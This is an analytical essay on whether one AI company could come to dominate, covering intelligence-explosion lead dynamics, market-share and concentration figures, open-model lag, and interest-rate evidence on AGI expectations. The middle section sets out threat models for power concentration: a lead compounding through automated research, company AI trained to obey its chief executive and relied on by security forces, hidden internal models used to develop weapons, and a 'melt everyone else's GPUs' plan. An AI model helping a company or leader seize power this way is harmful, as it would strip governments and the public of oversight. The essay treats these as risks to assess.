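The argument about user data has weakened since Korinek and Vipra wrote. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Goldstein and Salib consider user data almost irrelevant to this process, though they accept it could matter again if AI has to learn physical jobs by guiding people through them. But creating practice problems and running the training cost money, so reinforcement learning may give richer developers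 a greater advantage even though it makes having more users less important.

Scarce chips can also help the leader's rivals, because some customers have to go elsewhere when the leader's data centres are full. Others may prefer a rival's product or pay for two, because one model writes better code and another is better at mathematics.

Goldstein and Salib point out that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. This is only one case, but Google had most of the advantages that are supposed to produce a monopoly.

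The essay makes a stronger case against a single winner than against an oligopoly, since it counts only about four companies at the frontier. It also describes the markets for advanced chips and chipmaking as substantially more concentrated than the market for models. If economic forces alone produce one winner, it could be a supplier such as Nvidia rather than an AI developer.

### How a small lead could become a large one

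When I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, he left open whether one group would control the result. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design might become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours, so a single project could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from a huge number of separate improvements, which developers would sell to one another or copy. He thought the whole economy would then speed up together, as it had after the invention of farming and after the industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry had not improved the brains of the people doing the inventing.

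The AI industry now looks more like Hanson's description, with several companies using similar methods and none far ahead of the others. But the debate was about what happens once AI can do the research itself, and no company has reached that point yet.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared how long AI would take to go from human level to far beyond it with how far the second project would be behind the first. If the transition takes decades, competitors have time to catch up. If it takes days, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and if the second AI project were that far behind, the first could complete a one-year transition before the second began its own.

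Leading AI companies are only months apart, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that even a lead this short could be enough for one company to pull far ahead. When AI enormously speeds up research, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger lead in ability. She sees a good chance that a company with such a lead around when AI can match human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) also thought in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the leading project could gain a huge advantage once AI surpassed human experts at AI research.

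For example, suppose the leader is two months ahead of a rival when the leader's AI makes its research ten times faster. Over the next two months, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 20, while the rival only reaches the level at which the leader sped up. The rival is still two months behind on the calendar, but the gap has grown from two months of progress at the old pace to 20.

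If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months before the speed-up, the leader's AI could handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the rival's at first and 32 times as long afterward.

The result assumes that the rival doesn't speed up before it reaches the level where the leader sped up, and that none of the leader's progress leaks. The table shows how the gap changes under different assumptions, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

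| What the rival does | Gap after 2 months | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 20 | 56 | 110 |
| Speeds up tenfold on reaching the level where the leader did | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Copies all of the leader's work one month late | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Speeds up tenfold at the same time as the leader | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first and last rows are both extreme. A rival two months behind has AI almost as good as the leader's, so its research should also be speeding up, though by less. The size of the lead also depends on the multiplier. At twice the normal pace, which is METR's recent estimate for Anthropic, a two-month lag equals only four months of progress at the normal pace.

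Even a very large technical lead would not automatically give a company power over governments, but Cotra describes two ways it could. The police and armed forces might depend on the leading company's AI because nothing else could protect them from that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would be relying on systems it did not control. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

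### What could keep rivals close

**Computing power.** AI researchers need chips to run their experiments, just as human researchers do. If labour and computing power matter equally, the formula METR used for coding implies that a hundred times as much research labour makes research only 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. A rival with the same AI labour and twice the computing power would move 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as fast as the leader. The rival would close a 20-month gap in about five months, unless the leader accelerated again.

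The leader could respond by selling its better AI and using the money to buy more chips. Winning companies could also use their AI to build the next generation and so pull far ahead, a possibility INET calls "intelligence feedback loops".

Returns may diminish quickly as the easiest improvements run out. Suppose a leader that is two months ahead works at ten times the normal pace for one month, then returns to normal. Its lead grows to 11 months of normal progress. If the rival goes through the same burst two months after the leader did, the lead is back to two months by the end of the third month. The leader would have less than three months to turn its advantage into something permanent.

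**Copying.** A company can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This is cheap, but it only works if outsiders can use the stronger model. A leader could prevent it by keeping its best AI for internal use, but would lose sales. Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply.

Rivals would also have to copy the leader much faster during an intelligence explosion. A six-month lag is short in an ordinary market, but if progress were ten times faster, it would equal five years of progress at the normal pace. The success of companies like DeepSeek is therefore good evidence against a lasting commercial monopoly, but much weaker evidence against the argument that very fast AI progress would produce a single winner.

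Theft makes a single winner less likely, though a thief would still need enough chips to run what they stole. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also considers developers' security too weak, and thinks there is a good chance that very powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen if a company delayed releasing them.

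**Governments.** A company has offices, staff and data centres that a government can search, regulate or take over. One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. AI companies would also have to grow enormously to rival governments in economic size. No company today earns as much as 1% of the world's economic output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which each of the four leading AI companies has revenue of $10 trillion in 2045, only about 1.5% of a $672 trillion world economy.

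However, economic size is a poor guide to military power if superintelligence can design new weapons. A government also has to notice the danger while it can still act, which is harder if the company hides its best system or already runs part of the government's security. Government responses are the least predictable part of the argument, given how poor the political forecasts in detailed AI scenarios have been so far.

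### How likely forecasters think it is

Company leaders discuss the possibility too. In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) gives more detail:

- An international body would set and enforce safety rules, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.
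- The main laboratories would merge, or would channel their work through one international consortium. Altman named this plan after Demis Hassabis.
- One developer would build AI that improves itself, gain overwhelming economic power and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman named this plan after Yudkowsky.

Altman favoured the international body and called the one-developer plan "terrible". Long Yue (龙玥), in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Altman included the plan only for completeness. He gave no probabilities in either account, so his remarks are evidence that the head of a leading company takes the idea seriously, but they can't be scored as a forecast. He also reportedly said that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors, and a company can race to avoid losing to a single winner even if it dislikes the prospect of one.

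*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

Routes that involve only the head of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. More than half of the risk involves a national leader. The most likely routes are that an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or that an elected leader allies with a leading AI company. nonplus rates company heads acting alone as less likely, mainly because their own government could notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

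These numbers are one person's judgement, with wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. They are also conditional on two assumptions, so a reader who gives a 50% chance that both hold would cut the 8% to 4%, then add the chance that a company head takes control if either fails.

The 8% covers superintelligence arriving at any time up to 2100, and it concerns control of the future, so it isn't a forecast about the AI market in the next few years either.

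## Monopoly forecasts compared with the market

Forecasts about who will lead a market are easier to check than forecasts about who will control the future, because companies publish their revenue and outsiders can test their products.

### Earlier technology companies

Long before ChatGPT, people expected certain technology companies to stay dominant. Four of the companies in the table lost leads that had looked secure, and two mostly kept theirs.

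| Company | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | The US government sued it in 1969 for monopolising computers. In the mid-1980s its managers expected $100 billion of revenue in 1990 | Revenue was $69 billion in 1990, and IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993 |
| AOL Time Warner | In 2001 the US communications regulator restricted its advanced instant messaging, fearing that it would dominate such services | The company lost almost $99 billion in 2002, and the regulator lifted the restriction in 2003 |
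| MySpace | A TechNewsWorld column called it a natural monopoly in January 2007 | Facebook overtook it worldwide in 2008, and its owner sold it for $35 million in 2011 |
| Nokia | *Forbes* asked on its cover in November 2007 whether anyone could catch the "cell phone king" | Samsung overtook it in 2012, and Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014 |
| Microsoft Windows | A US judge noted in 1999 that analysts expected its share of Intel-compatible PCs, already at least 95%, to rise further | Windows still runs most PCs, but Android and iOS run nearly all phones |
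| Google search | The law professor Tim Wu wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2010 that Google "owns" search | Google handled about 90% of US searches in 2020, according to the judge who ruled it a monopolist in 2024 |

Only some of these are forecasts, and none included a probability. The case against IBM was about power it already had, and *Forbes* asked a question without answering it.

The leads also lasted for very different lengths of time. Facebook overtook MySpace about fifteen months after the column appeared. Goldstein and Salib use MySpace to show how quickly users can move from one large network to another. Nokia stayed ahead for more than four years after the *Forbes* cover, so a forecast that it would lead until 2011 would have come true.

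IBM, AOL and Nokia lost ground mainly because customers moved to a different kind of product: personal computers, broadband and touchscreen smartphones. Analysts in 1999 were right that Windows would keep its position on PCs, but PCs became less important than they probably expected once people started using phones to go online.

There seems to be no systematic collection of such predictions, so these six cases are only illustrations. Two successes out of six can't be read as a base rate, because the figure depends on who picks the cases. Wu's article also named Facebook in social networking, eBay in auctions, Apple in online content and Amazon in retail. Of his five companies, only Apple has clearly lost its lead, to streaming services such as Spotify and Netflix.

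But Wu chose companies that already looked dominant, and leading a market isn't the same as monopolising it. In November 2025 a US judge ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, was not a monopolist, because he counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors. To get a base rate, someone would have to list every technology company with more than half of its market in a given year and check them all a decade later.

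### OpenAI's early lead

At the start of 2023 OpenAI had the most popular chatbot, and some people doubted that newcomers could catch up. That June an investor in India asked Sam Altman whether a small team with $10 million could build a serious competitor. Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training such models, but that they should try anyway. DeepSeek released its $5 million model eighteen months later.

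Some legal scholars also expected one or a few companies to dominate the market. Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning was a natural monopoly, and in 2024 he and Ganesh Sitaraman called for regulation before a few companies became too strong. Goldstein and Salib point out that these analyses predate reasoning models and DeepSeek's demonstration of how cheaply a follower could catch up.

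OpenAI kept its lead in revenue for about three and a half years after launching ChatGPT. Anthropic passed it in the second quarter of 2026 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time*, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). OpenAI's share of their combined revenue therefore fell from roughly 70% to 37% in twelve months.

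These figures exaggerate Anthropic's lead because the companies count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*, 2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50 billion by its own count, and the widely quoted figure of $70 billion comes from counting those sales in full (Axios, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, October 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its lead is therefore about $31 billion on the companies' own figures, but only about $11 billion if both count partner sales in full.

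AI developers rank differently on other measures. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in its report on business use of AI, *2026* (2026), how much businesses spend on models through APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a model. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, counts how many of the American businesses that use Ramp, a payments company, pay each AI developer. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the number of people using Google's Gemini app and the revenue of its whole cloud division, which includes ordinary storage and computing. Yang Liang (杨亮), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026), gives OpenAI's user numbers.

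| Measure, late 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion | $30.7 billion, all cloud services |
| Business spending on models through APIs | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Share of businesses on Ramp that pay the company | 44.8% | 40.6% | No figure |
| Users | No figure | 1.2 billion a week | 1 billion, period not stated |

Anthropic leads among businesses, while OpenAI and Google have far larger consumer audiences than you would expect from their shares of API spending. If we judged the forecast that "one company will win AI" today, the winner would depend on which row of the table we used.

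Many businesses also buy from both leaders. In Kharazian's data, 56.8% of businesses pay for AI, 44.8% pay Anthropic, and 40.6% pay OpenAI, so at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) pay both. That is half of the businesses that pay for AI. Customers who already use two suppliers can easily move their spending between them, which makes it harder for either company to raise prices.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, has a much smaller share, but it grew from 4.1% to 6.3% of Ramp's businesses in October. Kharazian expects a three-way race, but that forecast is based on one month of fast growth, and Ramp's customers may not be typical of American businesses.

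### Whether open models faded

Two predictions about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, contradict each other. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, who argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning lasting protection from competitors. He expected free models to become good enough that people would no longer pay for restricted ones. A year later, Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that open models would fade, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods and would keep their best algorithms secret.

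Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
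| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so changes in it depend partly on release dates.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the gap is about twice as long in cybersecurity. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models four months behind American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what researchers cared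 about when they made it.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about the ability of open models was therefore wrong. The best models are still closed, but open models have stayed within three to seven months of them. His plans for national security also depended on secrecy giving the United States a lasting advantage. A lead of that length gives it some time, but doesn't stop other countries from getting the technology.

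The Google memo was right that competitors would catch up but wrong about what customers would pay for. Menlo Ventures reports that open models account for 19% of business usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If both shares refer to the same market, open models bring in less than a fifth as much money as closed ones for the same amount of usage. Cheap models can still limit what the leaders charge. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

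Cloutier and colleagues think this pressure became serious only recently. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, while the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

### The lead between laboratories

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it in late 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, in their review of the scenario, estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader objected that the companies had specialised in different things, so it no longer made sense to call any of them the leader. The reader also complained that Lifland and Kokotajlo had not named the leader, which makes their estimate hard to check.

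The scenario was more accurate about China, which it puts a few months behind. Raschka's 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this, although he compares public models and the scenario is about the companies' best internal ones.

The scenario also gives its leading company annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic has passed that revenue and OpenAI has nearly reached it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the two companies' valuations at roughly $1.2 trillion and $1.25 trillion. The scenario was therefore about right on the size of the industry's success, but the valuation it predicted for one company is now split between two.

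Rankings of AI models by ability depend on the index used. In Parekh's comparison from late November, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the same score. In October, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

Anthropic looks stronger on Raschka's index. Its models were the first to reach the level he gives Ergo, in June, and the level he gives Kimi, in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on 3 December. OpenAI or Google may have led in between, but these three results over six months suggest a more stable leader than the tied scores do. They don't suggest a large lead, since a free model matched the September level 64 days later.

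The OECD's June 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence markets* compares models on price as well as quality. A model is on the paper's "economic frontier" if no other model performs better for the same price. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually stayed there for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. This is good evidence against lasting dominance by one developer, but a developer that still has the most capable model can drop off the frontier because a competitor is cheaper.

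### Measuring concentration

Menlo Ventures' shares of API spending are the best basis for calculating the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), because they cover one market in two successive years. For 2026, the squares of the three largest shares add up to 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067, and the remaining 5% could add at most 25.

A wider definition of the market includes everything businesses spend on using AI, including applications built on the models. Menlo Ventures puts this at $177 billion, of which the leading laboratories receive 69%. Dividing that 69% in the same proportions as API spending gives Anthropic about 40%, OpenAI 23% and Google 7%. The HHI is then about 2,240 if ten equal companies share the other 31%, or about 3,100 if a single company has all of it.

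The table also includes the two leaders' total revenue, which overstates concentration because it leaves out other companies. The last column divides 10,000 by the HHI, which gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI.

| Market | Shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, 2025 | 40%, 27%, 21% | About 2,800 | 3.6 |
| API spending, 2026 | 55%, 31%, 9% | About 4,070 | 2.5 |
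| All business spending on using AI, 2026 | 40%, 23%, 7%, ten others | About 2,240 | 4.5 |
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI only, third quarter of 2026 | 63%, 37% | About 5,340 | 1.9 |

The wider definition almost halves the index for 2026, but this estimate is also the roughest. The assumed split implies about $71 billion a year for Anthropic, which is close to four times its third-quarter revenue. It also implies about $40 billion a year for OpenAI, but business customers provide only around half of OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue.

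All four figures are above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Concentration in API spending also rose sharply in a year, mostly because Anthropic grew and Google's share fell from 21% to 9%. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that one company would have more than half of this market in 2026 was right, at least according to figures from an investor in Anthropic.

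A 55% share is just above the level below which American courts rarely find monopoly power, but that power must also last. Anthropic had 40% a year ago, and OpenAI had about half of the market in 2023. The leaders also seem unable to charge what they like. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a given amount of text fell by 21% in a month.

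The evidence fits an oligopoly much better than a monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI together took 86% of API spending in 2026, up from 67% in 2025. Cloutier and colleagues call them a duopoly, and the OECD describes the wider market for models as "highly oligopolistic". People who warned that a few companies would control AI, as Narechania and Sitaraman did, have a much better record so far than people who expected a single company to do so.

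The International Center for Law & Economics argues in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* that nobody has shown lasting market power or harm to competition. More than a year earlier, it had called worries about an AI monopoly overstated, so it is partly defending its own forecast. It is right that nobody has shown lasting power, but the market is too young to have produced much evidence of it.

### Where a monopoly could still come from

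The chip market is one candidate for a monopoly. Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023, according to the OECD, and that share alone puts the HHI at 8,100 (90²) or higher. The three largest cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market. These figures are three years old, and Goldstein and Salib point out that Google now competes with Nvidia using its own chips.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the industry, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build one. Chip and computing companies do well in all four, but the leading AI laboratories do well enough to justify their valuations in only one. Even then, they share the profits of an oligopoly.

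A company that owns several layers of the industry could use one to control another. The OECD warns that a cloud company could favour its own models, bundle them with other products or give competitors worse access to chips. Google develops models, designs chips and runs a cloud business, so its 9% share of API spending may understate its long-term strength. The OECD also notes that search and social media grew more concentrated over time, so having many competitors early on doesn't guarantee that a market will have many later.

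The cost of competing is also rising quickly. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about eleven years of revenue at its October rate. Few newcomers could sign such contracts. But the commitments could also bankrupt a leader whose sales fall short, so they are better evidence of high barriers to entry than of a secure lead.

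Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier in private. For example, if Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about five months behind Anthropic's internal models instead of three.

In February 2026, the same reader who criticised Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate guessed that companies had their best coding models only about a month before customers did. Later reports suggest a larger gap. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

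If companies kept their best models private, revenue and public test scores would be poor measures of who was ahead, and competitors could no longer use distillation to catch up. But Axios describes two companies with powerful unreleased models, which is evidence of a larger gap between private and public AI, not of a single leader.

### Forecasts that depend on superintelligence

The current market is strong evidence against some monopoly forecasts and weak evidence against others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that high fixed costs will leave one dominant developer. Suppose the reader also thinks the chance of seeing several close competitors by 2026 was 20% if that theory is right and 90% if it is wrong. Seeing those competitors should then lower the 30% to about 9%.

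A reader might give the same 30% chance to a different claim, that one company will dominate if superintelligence arrives. Under this claim, the leader pulls away only after AI takes over most of the research, so close competition before then is almost as likely if the claim is true (say 80%) as if it is false (90%). The same evidence of close competition therefore lowers the 30% only to about 28%.

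Competition today still matters a little for this second kind of forecast, because it affects how far ahead the leading company will be when research speeds up. A lead of zero to two months is a smaller head start than the three to nine months in *AI 2027*. Several well-funded competitors also make it more likely that another company will reach the same point soon afterwards.

Better evidence would come from inside the laboratories. The theory would gain support if the leader's internal models moved further ahead of its competitors' as AI did more of the research, even if market shares stayed the same, and would lose support if competitors kept up despite a large speed-up. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this can't settle the question because there is no equally detailed assessment of OpenAI or Google.

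A forecast of this kind is also void if superintelligence doesn't arrive by the forecast's deadline. For example, someone might forecast a 30% chance of a single dominant company if superintelligence arrives by 2030. If it doesn't arrive by then, four evenly matched companies in 2030 would not count for or against the forecast.

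## What economists, investors and bettors expect

People who never publish an AI forecast still act on their expectations when they save, lend money or buy shares. Market prices combine the beliefs of many people who lose money if they are wrong. But prices reflect only what investors believe, and nobody can tell whether a belief about 2040 is accurate until much closer to that year.

### The interest-rate test

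Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, to forecast transformative AI. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. If many people expected either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, and real rates would rise. The simplest version of the theory is:

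r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and a yearly risk of extinction adds to it. σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, the real rate is 2% with growth of 1% a year and 31% with growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI.

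Actual rates are far below that. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but not historically unusual. He concluded that markets weren't confidently predicting 30% growth in the next few decades, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%. In their original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had written that rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly wrong.

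Low rates are also compatible with a moderate chance of transformative AI. Suppose there is some chance that growth will jump from 1% to 30% in ten years' time and stay there. After 20 years of such growth, people would be so rich that the payout from a bond would mean almost nothing to them. Investors would therefore value a 30-year bond almost entirely for the case in which the jump doesn't happen. With the same values of ρ and σ, the formula gives these rates:

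| Chance that 30% growth starts in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 20.5% |

A real rate of about 3% is therefore good evidence that investors don't consider an economic explosion nearly certain, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 30% chance. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used interest rates and asset prices to argue that investors thought transformative AGI unlikely. That argument is reasonable, but we can't tell from interest rates whether investors see a 1% chance or a 10% chance, because ordinary economic news moves rates by more than the gap between those two beliefs would.

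Real rates have risen since March, and the US 10-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that investors and analysts attributed much of the rise to borrowing. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by then, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and governments were also borrowing heavily. If companies' borrowing is the cause, the rise shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, but not that savers expect it to make them rich or kill them.

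Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames high long-term interest rates on government deficits rather than expectations of AGI. When AI shares fell sharply in November, the interest rate that markets expected for ten-year loans starting in ten years did not fall. But this evidence covers only one week, when investors were worried about permits for data centres rather than whether AGI was possible.

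### Bond yields around model releases

Yields on US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). Yields should rise if new models make investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. The study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted for weeks afterwards.

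To check whether the fall in yields could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes in yields around them. The fall was larger than chance would easily explain over the 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not over the 30 trading days on either side (p = 0.132).

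They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus' median date for AGI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around each one. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only in the first group, so the market reacted most to models that made AGI look closer.

In the simplest economic model, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or material abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions would total 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. Both totals are implausibly large, so Andrews and Farboodi looked for other explanations.

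One explanation for the falling yields is that AI could make government debt safer by raising growth and tax revenue. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, questioned whether the falling yields meant that investors expected lower growth, and they and Hanno Lustig proposed this explanation. But if investors had come to think the debt was safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, and it did not clearly change.

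Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) is fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it provides little evidence of what they expect. It found that yields rose after releases of open-weight models and fell after releases of closed ones. Expectations about how soon AGI will arrive don't easily explain that difference alone.

### Why rates could stay low even if AGI is close

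The interest-rate test works only if people who expect AGI soon have enough money to affect the market. Halperin says people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars based on this belief, but that is little compared with the market for government debt. An investor who is sure that rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before others agree. Investors could therefore be right about AGI and still have little effect on rates.

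The test also assumes that bond buyers will share in the growth. If AI made the owners of AI companies enormously rich while most people's wages fell, people who depend on wages would have more reason to save, even though the economy was growing quickly. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the real interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero.

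A year earlier, Maresca (2025) published a model in which households race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes rates *up* well before any breakthrough. Both models are reasonable, so the direction of the effect depends on assumptions about who owns what. People who fear that AI could leave them poorer also save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence against AGI than the simple formula implies.

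### How much growth economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, so the sample may not be typical.

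Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030, nearly the same as the LEAP panel's. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. Economists gave the slow scenario 39% on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public 18%.

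They also forecast average yearly growth in US economic output, first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the medians:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
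| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' highest median forecast is far below the 30% in the interest-rate test. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different economic effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected it to arrive at different times. Many economists expect regulation, slow adoption and infrastructure shortages to limit growth.

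If the economists are right, something close to AGI could arrive by 2030 and raise growth by only about one percentage point, which would barely show up in interest rates. Low rates would then be evidence against explosive economic growth but not against AGI. The economists could be wrong about the effects, since they have no experience of an economy with such machines. Their forecasts for 2025 to 2029 can't be tested until 2030.

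### What share prices reveal about monopoly

A high share price doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect a company to become a monopoly. The price depends on expected profits, and investors may expect those to rise because the whole market will grow. Chow and colleagues point out that the effect of faster growth on share prices is itself unclear, because growth also raises interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. A risk of extinction also lowers share prices.

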